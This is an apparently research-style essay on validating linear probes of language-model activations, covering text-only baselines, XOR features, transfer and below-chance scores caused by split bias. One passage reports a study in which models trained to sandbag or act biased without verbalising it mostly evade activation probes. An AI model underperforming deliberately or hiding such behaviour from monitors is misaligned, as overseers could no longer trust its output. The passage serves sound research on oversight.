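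The Spanish result is harder to interpret. `sp_en_trans` has only 354 statements, so the test set is small and the interval is wide. The negated dataset contains the same word pairs with "does not mean" in place of "means", which reverses every label. A word that predicts truth in one version should predict falsehood in the other, so if there is a real word cue, wording should predict the labels about equally well in both datasets. But the estimates are 0.65 and 0.49 (or 0.56 with the linear classifier on the negated version). Either the cue is weak or much of the 0.65 is due to a lucky choice of test statements. Either way, a probe score of 0.95 would be well above what wording alone achieves, but a score of 0.70 would not.

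The floor for common claims is much better established, because the dataset has 4,450 statements. GPT-3 wrote the claims and people labelled them. Marks and Tegmark then removed surplus true claims so that the two labels were equally frequent, but this does not balance individual words across the labels. A probe that scores 0.75 on this dataset covers half the distance from chance to a perfect score, but only about a third of the distance from the floor of 0.62 (0.13 / 0.38 = 0.34).

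In `larger_than`, wording can predict the label even though each number appears equally often in true and false statements. The dataset contains all 1,980 ordered pairs of 45 numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, in statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." Every number occurs in 44 true statements and 44 false ones, so counting single words doesn't help predict the label. But word order does, because "ninety-nine" makes the statement true whenever it comes first and false whenever it comes second. An n-gram such as "than ninety" shows that the second number is in the nineties. A classifier can learn a value for each number from the training labels, then subtract the second number's value from the first's to predict the label without any knowledge of arithmetic.

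A linear probe could do the same if the activation at the full stop contained the two numbers and their order in the sentence. As with the carry in addition, a near-perfect score therefore does not show that the model compared them. Testing the probe on a different dataset is more informative, because the value learned for "ninety-nine" does not help with Spanish vocabulary.

### What the floor depends on

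The score a classifier can reach from wording alone (the wording floor) depends on its text features and training data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), which sorts questions into six levels of difficulty, weighted word counts predicted the level with 73 per cent accuracy. Sentence embeddings, vectors meant to summarise a whole sentence, reached only 62 per cent despite being more elaborate. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-based classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A fair wording floor therefore requires training more than one kind of text classifier on the same examples as the probe.

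Word counts can miss surface cues that depend on how two passages relate. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes an example in MedHallu, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, which are claims that a model makes up. GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's pairs of responses with the reference answer in its prompt. According to *PARALLAX*, the difference between the activations for the two responses therefore reflects agreement with the reference answer instead of hallucination. A classifier that only counted words in the response could score poorly, which would give the benchmark a low text-only baseline even though the label could still be recovered from the text.

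Researchers also cannot keep raising the floor by using better text classifiers. A large language model trained on the statements would predict their truth very well because it contains knowledge of where cities are, which the floor is supposed to exclude. Garg recommends stating which features count as surface features before looking at the probe's score, and reporting several floors based on increasingly rich descriptions of the text when no single choice is obvious.

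Garg assumes the ceiling is the highest possible value, because the training statements do not contain the facts needed to estimate it. If the real ceiling is lower, for instance because some labels are ambiguous, then U is too low for a probe above the floor. An underestimated floor makes U too high. Garg therefore treats U as approximate. The truth-dataset floors come from a single new preprint by one researcher, though anyone can recompute them from the released statements without running a language model.

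### Probes against text classifiers in other work

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe's result as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that the probe's best score beats the strongest baseline. One baseline always guesses the more common label, and the other classifies the text of the question. Taking the best score gives the probe a small advantage because it gets one attempt per layer. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by using only the training data to choose the layer.

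In several recent studies, probes clearly outperform text-only methods. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a request calls for, and counted a prediction as correct only if all three aspects of the label were right. The probes reached 94.0 per cent accuracy, while three text-only methods reached between 83 and 86. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes reached 60.5 per cent and the text methods 36 to 39. The probes' lead over the best text method grew from 8 points to 22, which is good evidence that they use more than word cues. But their accuracy fell by a third, and their U, by Garg's formula, fell from 0.57 to 0.36. The probes may have relied on some of the same cues as the text methods, or the misleading requests may also be harder for the model.

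On sentiment, too, a probe transferred from one model to another clearly outperformed the word-based classifier, with an AUROC of 0.97 against 0.83. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, which reports this result, attributes the gap to phrases such as "not bad", whose sentiment differs from that of the separate words.

The margin is smaller for emotions. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) used probes to choose among ten emotions. They scored 63.6 per cent at layer 11, against 54.6 for weighted word counts. A probe on the token embeddings, before any attention step, scored 54.5, close to the word counts, as expected given that embeddings only identify the words. The model's layers therefore add about nine points to what the words alone provide.

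*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that its probe did significantly better than the best of several word-count classifiers. The probe and the classifiers were trained on synthetic conversations and tested on separate datasets, where word cues from the training set may no longer apply. The probe also learns how much weight to give each token, so it is not an ordinary linear probe.

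Response length, like wording, can be a cue to the truth label. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a probe that detects hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.894, while ranking the same responses by length alone gives 0.664. Among responses of similar length, the probe still scored 0.881, so length explains little of its success. This comparison does not measure how well a classifier would do from the words alone.

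The text classifier must also receive all the text that the probed activations could reflect. *Why2Speak* probes a model for its decision whether to intervene. The probes beat a classifier given only the prompt by a modest margin before the model writes out its reasoning, and by a much larger one afterwards. The researchers infer that the reasoning adds information about the decision. However, the later probes use activations that follow the reasoning, while the classifier still receives only the prompt. The decision may be plain from the words of the reasoning, which could be tested by running a text classifier on them.

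### Removing the text that gives the behaviour away

Another way to test a probe is to remove the obvious textual evidence and measure how well the probe still performs. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) does this for probes that detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. The evidence may be a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) or the model's written reasoning. Filtering out these tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

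They also trained models that show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the probes had an AUROC of 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluations, where the text could reveal the behaviour. The lower figures come from the specially trained models, so the differences do not show the effect of removing tokens for a single probe. The sandbagging gap is also 38 points, the same as the top of the range for filtering, so the two results may overlap and should not count as separate confirmations.

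For sandbagging, 0.51 is practically chance. Most likely, the probe had been detecting instructions or statements about sandbagging and found none in the silent models. But the special training may also have changed how the behaviour appears in the activations, or produced a different behaviour, so the probe could fail even if it had been detecting more than explicit text. The filtering result is less open to this objection because it does not depend on the specially trained models. However, the smallest drop from filtering was 8 points, so the dependence on explicit text varies a great deal between settings.

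## Probes that read combinations of words

A classifier that adds up one number per word cannot apply the rule "exactly one of these two words is present". This rule is called exclusive-or, written a XOR b for two yes/no features a and b. A linear probe can sometimes apply it because the probe works on activations, where the model may already have combined the words. If probes can recover such combinations, balancing a dataset word by word does not remove every shortcut based on wording.

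### Why XOR needs a third direction

Suppose that activations vary in only two directions, one for a and one for b. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the four possible inputs sit at the corners of a square. XOR is true at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are diagonally opposite, and false at the other two corners. A linear probe gives each corner the score

s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c,

so the two diagonals have the same total:

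s(1, 0) + s(0, 1) = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = w₁ + w₂ + 2c.

To get XOR right, a linear probe would need positive scores for both points on one diagonal and negative scores for both points on the other. The two diagonals would then have different totals, but a linear probe always gives them the same total, so no straight line separates the two classes.

A line can still separate one of the four cases from the other three. The rule "a or b" does this, and it agrees with XOR except when both features are true. If the four cases are equally common, the rule is right 75 per cent of the time, which is the best any linear probe can do in two dimensions. A probe for an XOR therefore has to beat 75 per cent, not 50, before its accuracy is evidence that the activations encode the XOR.

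A fitted probe may not reach 75 per cent accuracy. Both classes have the same average, (½, ½), and Belrose and colleagues proved that the best logistic probe then gives every input the same answer. AUROC shows this failure more clearly than accuracy does. The score a + b − ½ implements the "or" rule and is 75 per cent accurate, but it ranks only half of the true–false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.5.

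A third direction changes this. If the model adds an entry that is 1 when XOR is true, the corners move to (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and the probe can simply use the third entry. The extra direction does not have to stand for XOR itself. One for "a and b" works as well, since

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b).

Once the four groups no longer lie in one plane, a linear probe can recover every yes/no function of a and b.

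If "not" shifts the activation by the same vector whatever name the statement begins with, the four groups form a parallelogram and a linear probe can't read XOR. The probe can read XOR if the shift depends on the name strongly enough to move one group out of the plane of the other three.

### A random word at the end of the prompt

Whether language models supply this third direction became a question after an experiment on unsupervised probes. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method Burns and colleagues proposed for finding truth without truth labels, turns each question into two texts that end in opposite answers. For a film review, one text says that its sentiment is positive and the other that it is negative. CCS subtracts the average activation from each half of the data, so that the probe cannot simply detect the answer word. It then looks for a probe whose probabilities for the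 two texts, p⁺ and p⁻, make

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

small. The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is zero when the probe is certain about one of the texts.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes/no feature of the questions can meet these requirements. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero, even if h is unrelated to truth.

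They then tried a meaningless feature, adding "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. They took activations from layer 30 of Chinchilla-70B, a Google DeepMind model. CCS and two other unsupervised methods classified the sentiment of film reviews well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced accuracy on sentiment to 50 per cent. Many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

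A logistic probe trained on the correct sentiment labels worked well in all their experiments, so the activations still contained the information about sentiment. But the extra words had made another feature more prominent, and an unsupervised method has no labels for choosing between prominent features.

The successful "Banana" probe has to compute an XOR. It must give a high score to "positive" texts ending in "Shed" and "negative" texts ending in "Banana", and a low score to the other two kinds. Subtracting the averages removes the difference between "positive" and "negative" but leaves the XOR. More normalisation would not help, because removing every XOR with the answer word would also remove the sentiment classifier that CCS is meant to find. That classifier is an XOR too, since an answer is correct when the review and the answer word are both positive or both negative.

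In a more realistic version, Farquhar and colleagues inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, who thinks the review is positive or negative. The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only detect whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice or each appears once, rather than a representation of what Alice believes. A classifier that weighs each word separately would miss this pattern.

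### The Alice and Bob experiment

Marks was sceptical of the "Banana" result because it required a model to represent the XOR of two unrelated words linearly. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the result, replied that this might be common, because if a model has directions for two features a and b and for a XOR b, later layers could compute any yes/no function of a and b with a weighted sum. In January 2024 Marks ran an experiment to prove him wrong.

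The experiment that put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of the city statements used probes at layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. There are eight kinds of input, depending on the name, whether the statement contains "not", and whether it is true. The table also lists the association, meaning whether the city and country belong together, regardless of what the statement says.

| Statement | `has_alice` | `has_not` | Association | `label` (true?) | `has_alice` XOR `has_not` |
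|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: The city of Kaifeng is in Mexico. | no | no | no | no | no |
| Bob: The city of Calgary is in Canada. | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Bob: The city of Chicago is not in the United States. | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Bob: The city of Shanghai is not in Mexico. | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Alice: The city of Tijuana is in the United Arab Emirates. | yes | no | no | no | yes |
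| Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand. | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy. | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

Marks cared most about `has_alice` XOR `has_not`, because it has no meaning that would plausibly be useful for a model to track. A linear probe recovered it with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, even when he moved the names to the end of the statements and read the activation there. Probing for `has_true` XOR `has_banana` on random texts worked equally well. Marks concluded that Shah had been right.

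He also repeated the test after a normalisation like the one in CCS, subtracting the average activation from the negated statements and from the others separately. This makes `has_not` unreadable, but the probe for `has_alice` XOR `has_not` still worked. To see what that requires, let d₀ be the difference between "Alice" and "Bob" activations in plain statements, and d₁ the same difference in negated ones. After the subtraction, the four groups have the averages

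+d₀/2 (Alice, plain), −d₀/2 (Bob, plain), +d₁/2 (Alice, negated), −d₁/2 (Bob, negated).

XOR is true for plain "Alice" statements and negated "Bob" ones. The probe's weights must therefore give d₀ a positive score and d₁ a negative one, which is possible only if the two vectors point in different directions. So in LLaMA-2-13B, how a name affects the activation at the full stop depends on whether the statement contains "not".

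In the shuffled network, the XOR probe did no better than the simple rule "or", which is 75 per cent accurate. Both words were still readable there, so the third direction must come from something the model learned in training.

Attempts on other models were less successful. One commenter put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of 100,000 Amazon reviews and probed an unnamed internal model for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment. Probes for the separate features were over 90 per cent accurate, but the XOR probe's accuracy varied by layer and never exceeded 75 per cent. If the name were perfectly readable and sentiment were readable 90 per cent of the time, the "or" rule would score 70 per cent and correctly combining the two would score 90. The result is much closer to the "or" rule's score, though the commenter expressed low confidence in it. Another commenter reported that probes on Pythia-70M,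 a very small model, beat 75 per cent only at the last layer and at one stage of training. The finding on LLaMA-2-13B may not hold for every model or every pair of features.

### Truth as a combination of association and negation

In the city statements, truth is itself an XOR:

truth = association XOR `has_not`.

A statement is true if the city and country belong together and there is no "not", or if they do not belong together and there is one. Combining the label with `has_not` cancels the effect of the negation, so `has_not` XOR `label` gives whether the city and country belong together. A probe for this combination also did well in Marks's experiment, but this is much less surprising, because representing whether Turin and Italy belong together obviously helps a model predict text about either.

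This affects how to interpret a truth probe that works on both plain and negated statements. Suppose the model represents the association and the word "not", and its computation produces a third direction as a side effect. A linear probe could then recover truth even if the model never used truth for anything. Comparison with the shuffled network cannot rule this out, because shuffling also destroys the association. In `cities` alone, where no statement contains "not", truth and association are the same label.

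Marks had wondered how small models could judge whether a long prompt labels a film review correctly. He concluded that if the models represent XORs of word features, a probe could do quite well using combinations such as "contains 'great'" XOR "contains 'positive'", without any judgement of the prompt as a whole.

A wording floor has to allow for such combinations. On a dataset labelled by `has_alice` XOR `has_not`, a linear classifier on single words cannot beat 75 per cent, and adding pairs of neighbouring words does not help, because the name and "not" are far apart. A decision tree that checks for the name and then for "not" classifies every statement correctly. Garg's floors are less likely to miss such combinations than plain word counting, because two of the four text classifiers use trees and a third is a small neural network.

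### How XOR directions affect transfer

Truth probes often work on data unlike their training data, which gave Marks a strong reason to expect that models do not represent arbitrary XORs. Suppose that b is false throughout the training set. Then the labels a and a XOR b are identical, and a probe trained to detect a could equally well detect a XOR b. On a test set where b is always true, the two labels are opposites.

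How much damage this does depends on salience, meaning how much activations vary along each direction. Code a and b as +1 or −1. Their product ab is then +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so it carries the same information as XOR. Suppose that the activation is

x = (αa, βb, γab) + noise,

with noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. In training, b = +1, so the difference between the two classes points along θ = (α, 0, γ), and this is also the direction that logistic regression finds. The score of an activation, leaving out the noise, is

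θ · x = (α² + γ²)a when b = +1,
θ · x = (α² − γ²)a when b = −1.

The noise in the score has a standard deviation of √(α² + γ²) in both cases. With α = 2 and γ = 1, the signal in training is 5/√5 ≈ 2.24 standard deviations, which gives an accuracy of 98.7 per cent. When b flips, the signal falls to 3/√5 ≈ 1.34 standard deviations and the accuracy falls to 91.0 per cent.

| Strength of XOR (γ), with α = 2 | Accuracy with b as in training | Accuracy with b flipped |
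|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 1.5 | 99.4% | 75.8% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 50.0% |

The XOR direction makes the probe perform better on data like its training data and worse elsewhere. When α = γ, the case Marks first considered, the probe's output carries no information about a once b changes. He noted that the damage would be smaller if basic features such as a and b were more salient than their XORs, but he did not see why they should be, and he thought some damage would remain anyway.

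Shah thought the difference in salience was natural and doubted that it would reduce accuracy much. The formula squares the strengths, so an XOR half as strong as the basic feature contributes only a fifth of the score in training. Flipping b then leaves three-fifths of the original signal. The effect on accuracy depends on the noise. If the noise were half as large (equivalent to α = 4 and γ = 2), accuracy would fall only from nearly 100 per cent to 99.6.

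Marks's worry is more serious when many features change at once. Suppose that α = 2 and that ten other features, each with an XOR direction of strength 0.6, never vary in training. The probe puts a little weight on each of these directions. Its accuracy is 99.7 per cent in training, 99.4 when one of the ten features flips, 92.7 when five do and 55.8 when all ten do. This matches Marks's remark that probes tend to get steadily worse as the test data move further from the training data, but ordinary correlations between features could produce the same pattern.

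His plots support the idea that basic features are more salient. When he ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, `has_not` lay along the first and `has_alice` along the third, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth. A truth probe trained on "Alice" statements also transferred well to "Bob" statements, as it should if the XOR of name and truth is weak, but it transferred less well to negated statements. A ranking does not give the ratio of γ to α, so these results cannot be put into the formula.

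If b were true in exactly half of the training examples of each class, ab would average zero in both classes and the probe would give the XOR direction no weight. Balancing other features this way is therefore more reliable than assuming that γ is small.

### The same measurements in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had already found neural activity in which decoders transfer and combinations are also readable. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in monkeys performing a task with several variables. Among other things, they measured cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP), the accuracy of a linear decoder on conditions left out of its training. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of a decoder trained to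 tell triangles from circles on red shapes only, then tested on blue ones. This is Marks's transfer test, with colour in the role of b.

The other measure, shattering dimensionality, reflects how many ways of dividing the conditions a linear decoder can learn. Four conditions can be divided evenly in three ways: by shape, by colour and by the XOR of the two. A linear decoder can't read the XOR when the four groups of activations form a perfect square, an arrangement with high CCGP. It can when the groups are scattered at random in many dimensions, but CCGP is then poor. Bernardi and colleagues found that both measures were high in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex and hippocampus, and in simulated neural networks. The derivation above allows both to be high whenever γ is well below α but still large enough to stand out from the noise. Good transfer is therefore not evidence that XORs are absent,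 although Marks at first assumed it was.

CCGP can also change with the layer and the task. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) measures it for a hidden context that a model has to infer. The direction that encodes the context became more consistent across stimuli in later layers. In sessions without such inference, the shift between contexts varied with the stimulus. A salience ratio measured at one layer may therefore not apply to another.

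### Where the third direction might come from

One explanation is that XORs arise by chance. Between attention steps, activations pass through layers of neurons. In the simplest case, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. This cutoff makes a neuron's response to one feature depend on the others, so even random weights might produce XORs. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove something close to this in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. They show that in a wide enough layer with random weights, a linear probe can recover "a and b" for every pair of input features, provided that only a few features are active at once. If the probe can also read a and b separately, it can compute their XOR.

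The theorem may not apply to the shuffled network, which would explain why the network seems to contradict it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the width needed for a related, purpose-built layer, which grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. For 5,000 features that power is about 28 million, so bounds of this kind are informative only about networks far larger than LLaMA-2-13B. The layer in the theorem also receives each feature directly, while in the shuffled network the name makes up only a small part of the activation at the full stop.

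Fabien Roger used random networks to test the role of feature strength. He passed lists of +1 and −1 through ten untrained layers and probed the output for XORs of the entries. The probes failed when each feature appeared once in the input, but succeeded when the input contained many copies of a shorter list. Copies give each feature a larger share of every neuron's input, so the nonlinearity affects features jointly. Roger noted that features in language models are often redundant too, but perhaps not enough to produce this effect.

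Interference is another possible explanation and, unlike pure chance, it fits the shuffled network result. One commenter suggested that the model's computation of a changes slightly when b is present, for example because the words compete for attention. Attention weights add up to 1, so "not" takes some weight away from "Alice". If every attention step lost the same proportion of that weight, d₁ would be a shorter copy of d₀. The four groups would then form a trapezium, which is still flat, and no probe could separate the XOR. But trained attention steps focus on different words, so they would lose different proportions, and d₁ would also point in a different direction. This effect should be much weaker in a shuffled network, where attention is closer to even. Nobody in the discussion tested this directly.

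Marks favored a third explanation, in which the probe adds up many useful features that each happen to correlate slightly with the combination. For example, a single feature for "first name Michael and last name Jordan" would be useful to a model, and a probe could use it to obtain the XOR of the two names. It is harder to imagine enough such features for "Alice" and "not" to give nearly perfect accuracy, and Marks himself found this surprising.

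In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks to output the logical AND of every pair of 100 inputs, three of which were active at a time. For any pair v₁ and v₂, the neurons fell into four groups, by whether each input raised or lowered their activity. The table gives each group's output for typical weights, ignoring the other inputs.

| v₁ | v₂ | A: both raise it | B₁: only v₁ raises it | B₂: only v₂ raises it | C: both lower it |
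|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) of the neuron groups gives "and". Another weighted sum, (20/3)(B₁ + B₂ − 2C), gives XOR, although nothing required the network to compute it. XOR requires a weight of magnitude 13.3 on C, while recovering either input alone requires none above 4. Most fitting procedures penalise large weights, so Newgas argues that a probe will rely on the basic feature rather than XOR, which would explain why probes still transfer.

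The need for large weights is another sign of low salience, because a faint signal has to be multiplied by a larger number. But a penalty on weights does not remove XOR from the probe. In the derivation above, where the noise is equal in all directions, the usual penalty on squared weights shrinks θ without changing its direction. Newgas's networks also learned this solution only when few inputs were active. With ten or more active, they began to learn cruder ones, such as adding the two inputs together, which leaves XOR inaccessible.

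Recent work measures related effects in language models but does not repeat the Alice and Bob test. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) splits a word's activation into parts due to the word, its class and the interaction between them. In six language models, the interaction alone predicted a word's part of speech with a score of up to 0.94 and its grammatical role with a score of up to 0.84. An interaction appeared even in a model trained on an artificial language in which word and class had purely additive effects. Some non-additive structure therefore seems to arise even when it isn't useful, as the interference account requires. However, recovering a class from the interaction is a different task from recovering the XOR of two arbitrary words.

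*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) measures how parallel the shifts from words to their translations are in a small Gemma 4 model. The average at the final layer was 0.207, where 1 means that every word pair shifts in the same direction. It rose to 0.242 when the researchers replaced a block's feed-forward activation during the run. This increase occurred for all 18 language pairs and is consistent with the layers of neurons making shifts depend on the word. However, the increase was small, and interactions alone can't explain the low average because translations differ in many other ways.

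Shah also thought models might compute some XORs because they are useful. Negation reverses the meaning of many statements, so combining "not" with other features could help predict the next token. Usefulness cannot justify every XOR, because N features have roughly 2ᴺ of them if any number of features can combine. Shah expected models to hold XORs of two features but few of larger sets. Newgas quotes a result from *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) that computing many pairwise combinations takes far more neurons than storing the same number of features.

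Another commenter proposed that early layers compute many combinations before there is enough context to determine which ones are needed, and that later layers discard most of them. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes a similar progression in monkeys learning an XOR rule. Their neurons at first encoded all the available variables, then activity narrowed to fewer dimensions while the XOR that predicted the outcome became easier to decode across conditions. The analogy is loose, because the monkeys' brains changed over many trials, whereas a language model would have to do the narrowing within a single pass. If the proposal is right, Marks's test should show that XORs of irrelevant words are harder to recover from models trained to be compact, such as those that learn to imitate a larger model.

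## Why a probe can score below 50 per cent

When Marks posted his charts for the shuffled copy of LLaMA-2-13B, readers noticed that some probes had scored well below 50 per cent. The shuffled network cannot work out where a city is, so a probe for truth should have been right about half the time. Fabien Roger called experiments with such scores "sketchy".

Another commenter explained the objection. If the training and test statements are independent samples and the activations contain no information about the label, the probe should learn to always predict the more common label, and so be right at least half the time. A probe that is reliably wrong must therefore be using some information about the correct labels.

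Marks and the commenters settled on the explanation that the information comes from how he split the statements. He had held out a fifth of `cities` and a fifth of `neg_cities` for testing. Because the datasets are balanced, anything overrepresented in the training set is underrepresented in the test set.

### Ten statements about India

Suppose a dataset contains ten statements about India, five true and five false, and eight are randomly assigned to the training set. A probe that can detect "India" but not truth might learn to give every statement about India the label that was more common among those eight.

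There are 45 ways to choose the two test statements:

| Test statements | Number of splits | Training statements | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| two true | 10 | 3 true, 5 false | 0% |
| two false | 10 | 5 true, 3 false | 0% |
| one of each | 25 | 4 true, 4 false | 50% |

Whenever the training set has a majority, the rule gets both test statements wrong. When there is a tie, it gives both statements the same answer and gets one right. Ties occur in 25 of the 45 splits, so the average accuracy is (25/45) × 50 = 27.8 per cent.

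Reversing the rule's answers would give 72.2 per cent, but the reversed rule would not detect truth either. On an eleventh statement about India from outside the pool, both rules would be right half the time. The low score is a result of the split and gives no information about truth.

### Draws from a fixed pool

The same thing happens whenever someone draws without replacement from a pool with a fixed number of each label. Code true as +1 and false as −1, and let the N labels in the pool add up to zero. If the first statement drawn is true, the others add up to −1, so the next one has an expected label of −1/(N − 1). The correlation between any two draws is therefore

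−1 / (N − 1).

For the ten statements about India this is −1/9. Even this small value matters because a probe learns from the whole training set, and the training and test labels must cancel exactly. If the training set has two more false statements than true ones, the test set must have two more true than false. The test set is a quarter the size of the training set, so its imbalance is four times as large in proportion.

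The damage depends on how many statements share the word. For a rule that follows the training majority, with a fifth of the pool held out, the expected accuracy is:

| Statements in the balanced pool | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27.8% |
| 100 | 42.1% |
| 1,000 | 47.5% |
| 3,000 | 48.5% |

An imbalance between true and false across all 3,000 city statements would lower the probe's accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points. The probe can score well below 50 per cent only if it relies on words that occur in few statements. Adding statements about new countries does not help, because each new country adds another small set of statements.

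*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) studies the extreme case, where the test set is a single example. Cross-validation splits the data several times and fits a new model to each training set. In the leave-one-out version, every example is the test set once. When the held-out example is positive, the training set has one fewer positive than when it is negative, so its average label is slightly lower. A dummy model that ignores the inputs and outputs the negative of the average training label therefore gets a perfect AUROC of 1.

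Ordinary models score too low instead, because a model with nothing to learn tends to predict something near the training average. On random features and random labels, logistic regression had a mean AUROC of 0.23, far below the 0.5 expected from a fair test. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, and a nearest-neighbour method both averaged 0.48, as their predictions depended less on the training average. Larger test sets reduced the bias. With 250 to 300 examples in total, the dummy model's AUROC fell from 1 to 0.55 when the test set grew from one example to 100.

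These AUROCs pool predictions from many models, each with its own training average. But Marks fitted one probe per label, so a shift in the overall average would move all of that probe's scores by the same amount and leave the AUROC unchanged. Only a word-level dependence, as in the India example, could make a single probe rank true statements below false ones.

The bias matters most when there is little signal to detect. Austin and colleagues corrected it on 49 public datasets by removing from each training set one random example with the opposite label to the test example, which keeps the average training label constant. The median AUROC of logistic regression rose from 0.74 to 0.81. Models with an AUROC already close to 1 hardly changed, while on some hard datasets the uncorrected AUROC had been 0. The bias therefore has little effect on a truth probe that scores 95 per cent on the trained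 model, but it may lower the score of one that should reach 60.

The bias also distorts the baseline that the shuffled network was meant to supply. If a probe scores 65 per cent on the trained model and 35 per cent on the shuffled one, its gain from training should be measured from 50 per cent, which makes it 15 points rather than 30.

### Statements about the same city

Marks gave India as his example, but city names make smaller pools than countries. Every city appears in four statements across the two datasets. Suppose that "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq.", which is true, is in the test set. The other three are:

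| Statement | Label | What it has in common with the test statement |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Baghdad is not in Iraq. | false | city and country |
| The city of Baghdad is in China. | false | city, and the absence of "not" |
| The city of Baghdad is not in China. | true | city only |

The two statements most similar to the test statement both have the opposite label. This suggests a second cause for the low scores, besides the one in the thread. A statement's negated twin may be in the training set while the statement itself is in the test set. In a network that can detect words but not truth, the twins' activations differ mainly by the effect of "not", so a probe that has learned to call one false will tend to call the other false too.

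How much this matters depends on whether Marks held out the same rows from both datasets. Consider a rule that gives each statement the majority label of the training statements about the same city, and guesses when there is a tie or no such statement:

| How the statements are split | Expected accuracy of the city rule |
|---|---|
| `cities` alone | 10% |
| both datasets, each split separately | 16% |
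| both datasets, with the same rows held out | 50% |

With `cities` alone, the test statement's only relative has the opposite label, so the rule is wrong whenever that relative is in the training set, which is 80 per cent of the time. When the two datasets are split separately, each of the three relatives has an 80 per cent chance of being in training. The opposite label is then in the majority 70 per cent of the time, making the rule wrong. The labels tie 26 per cent of the time, and the rule is right only 3 per cent of the time. If the same rows are held out from both datasets, every training statement comes with its negated twin, so each city has equal numbers of true and false statements in training.

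With matching rows, each country's name would be exactly as common in true training statements as in false ones, so the India explanation fails too. The only word a probe could still exploit would be "not". If slightly more than half the negated statements in training were true, slightly less than half of those in the test set would be, and a probe that relied on this would score about 48 per cent.

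Marks did not specify whether the rows matched. Marks and Tegmark's public code repository, *geometry of truth*, includes a notebook for training probes on one dataset and testing them on another, but the repository's overview does not describe how the code draws the splits. The scores are evidence for separate splits, because matching rows would remove the word cues that could push a probe far below chance. This isn't certain, because the shuffled network may weakly combine city names with "not", and a probe could pick that up. Rerunning the experiment with matching rows would settle the question. If the accuracy rose to about 50 per cent, separate splits caused the low scores.

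Garg's wording classifiers scored slightly below chance on both datasets. This may be a mild version of the same effect, but the differences from chance are within the margin of error.

### Below-chance decoding in brain imaging

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they began to train classifiers on brain scans. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A participant sees two conditions, A and B, in each of four scanner runs. To control for order, A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. Suppose the conditions have no effect, and the scanner records 10 for whichever comes first and 20 for whichever comes second.

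| Run | Order | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | A, B | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | B, A | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | B, A | 20 | 10 |

Both conditions average 15, so a conventional comparison of means correctly finds no difference. If we hold out run 1 and train a classifier on the other three runs, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the training data, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. In run 1, A is 10 and B is 20, so it gets both wrong. The same happens when we hold out each of the other runs, so the accuracy is 0 per cent.

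The experimenters had balanced the order over the whole experiment, but splitting the data destroyed the balance in each part. A random split did the same to the `cities` dataset, in which Marks and Tegmark had balanced countries overall. Görgen and colleagues mention a related case, in which patients and their matched controls end up on different sides of the split. A statement and its negation are also a matched pair of this kind.

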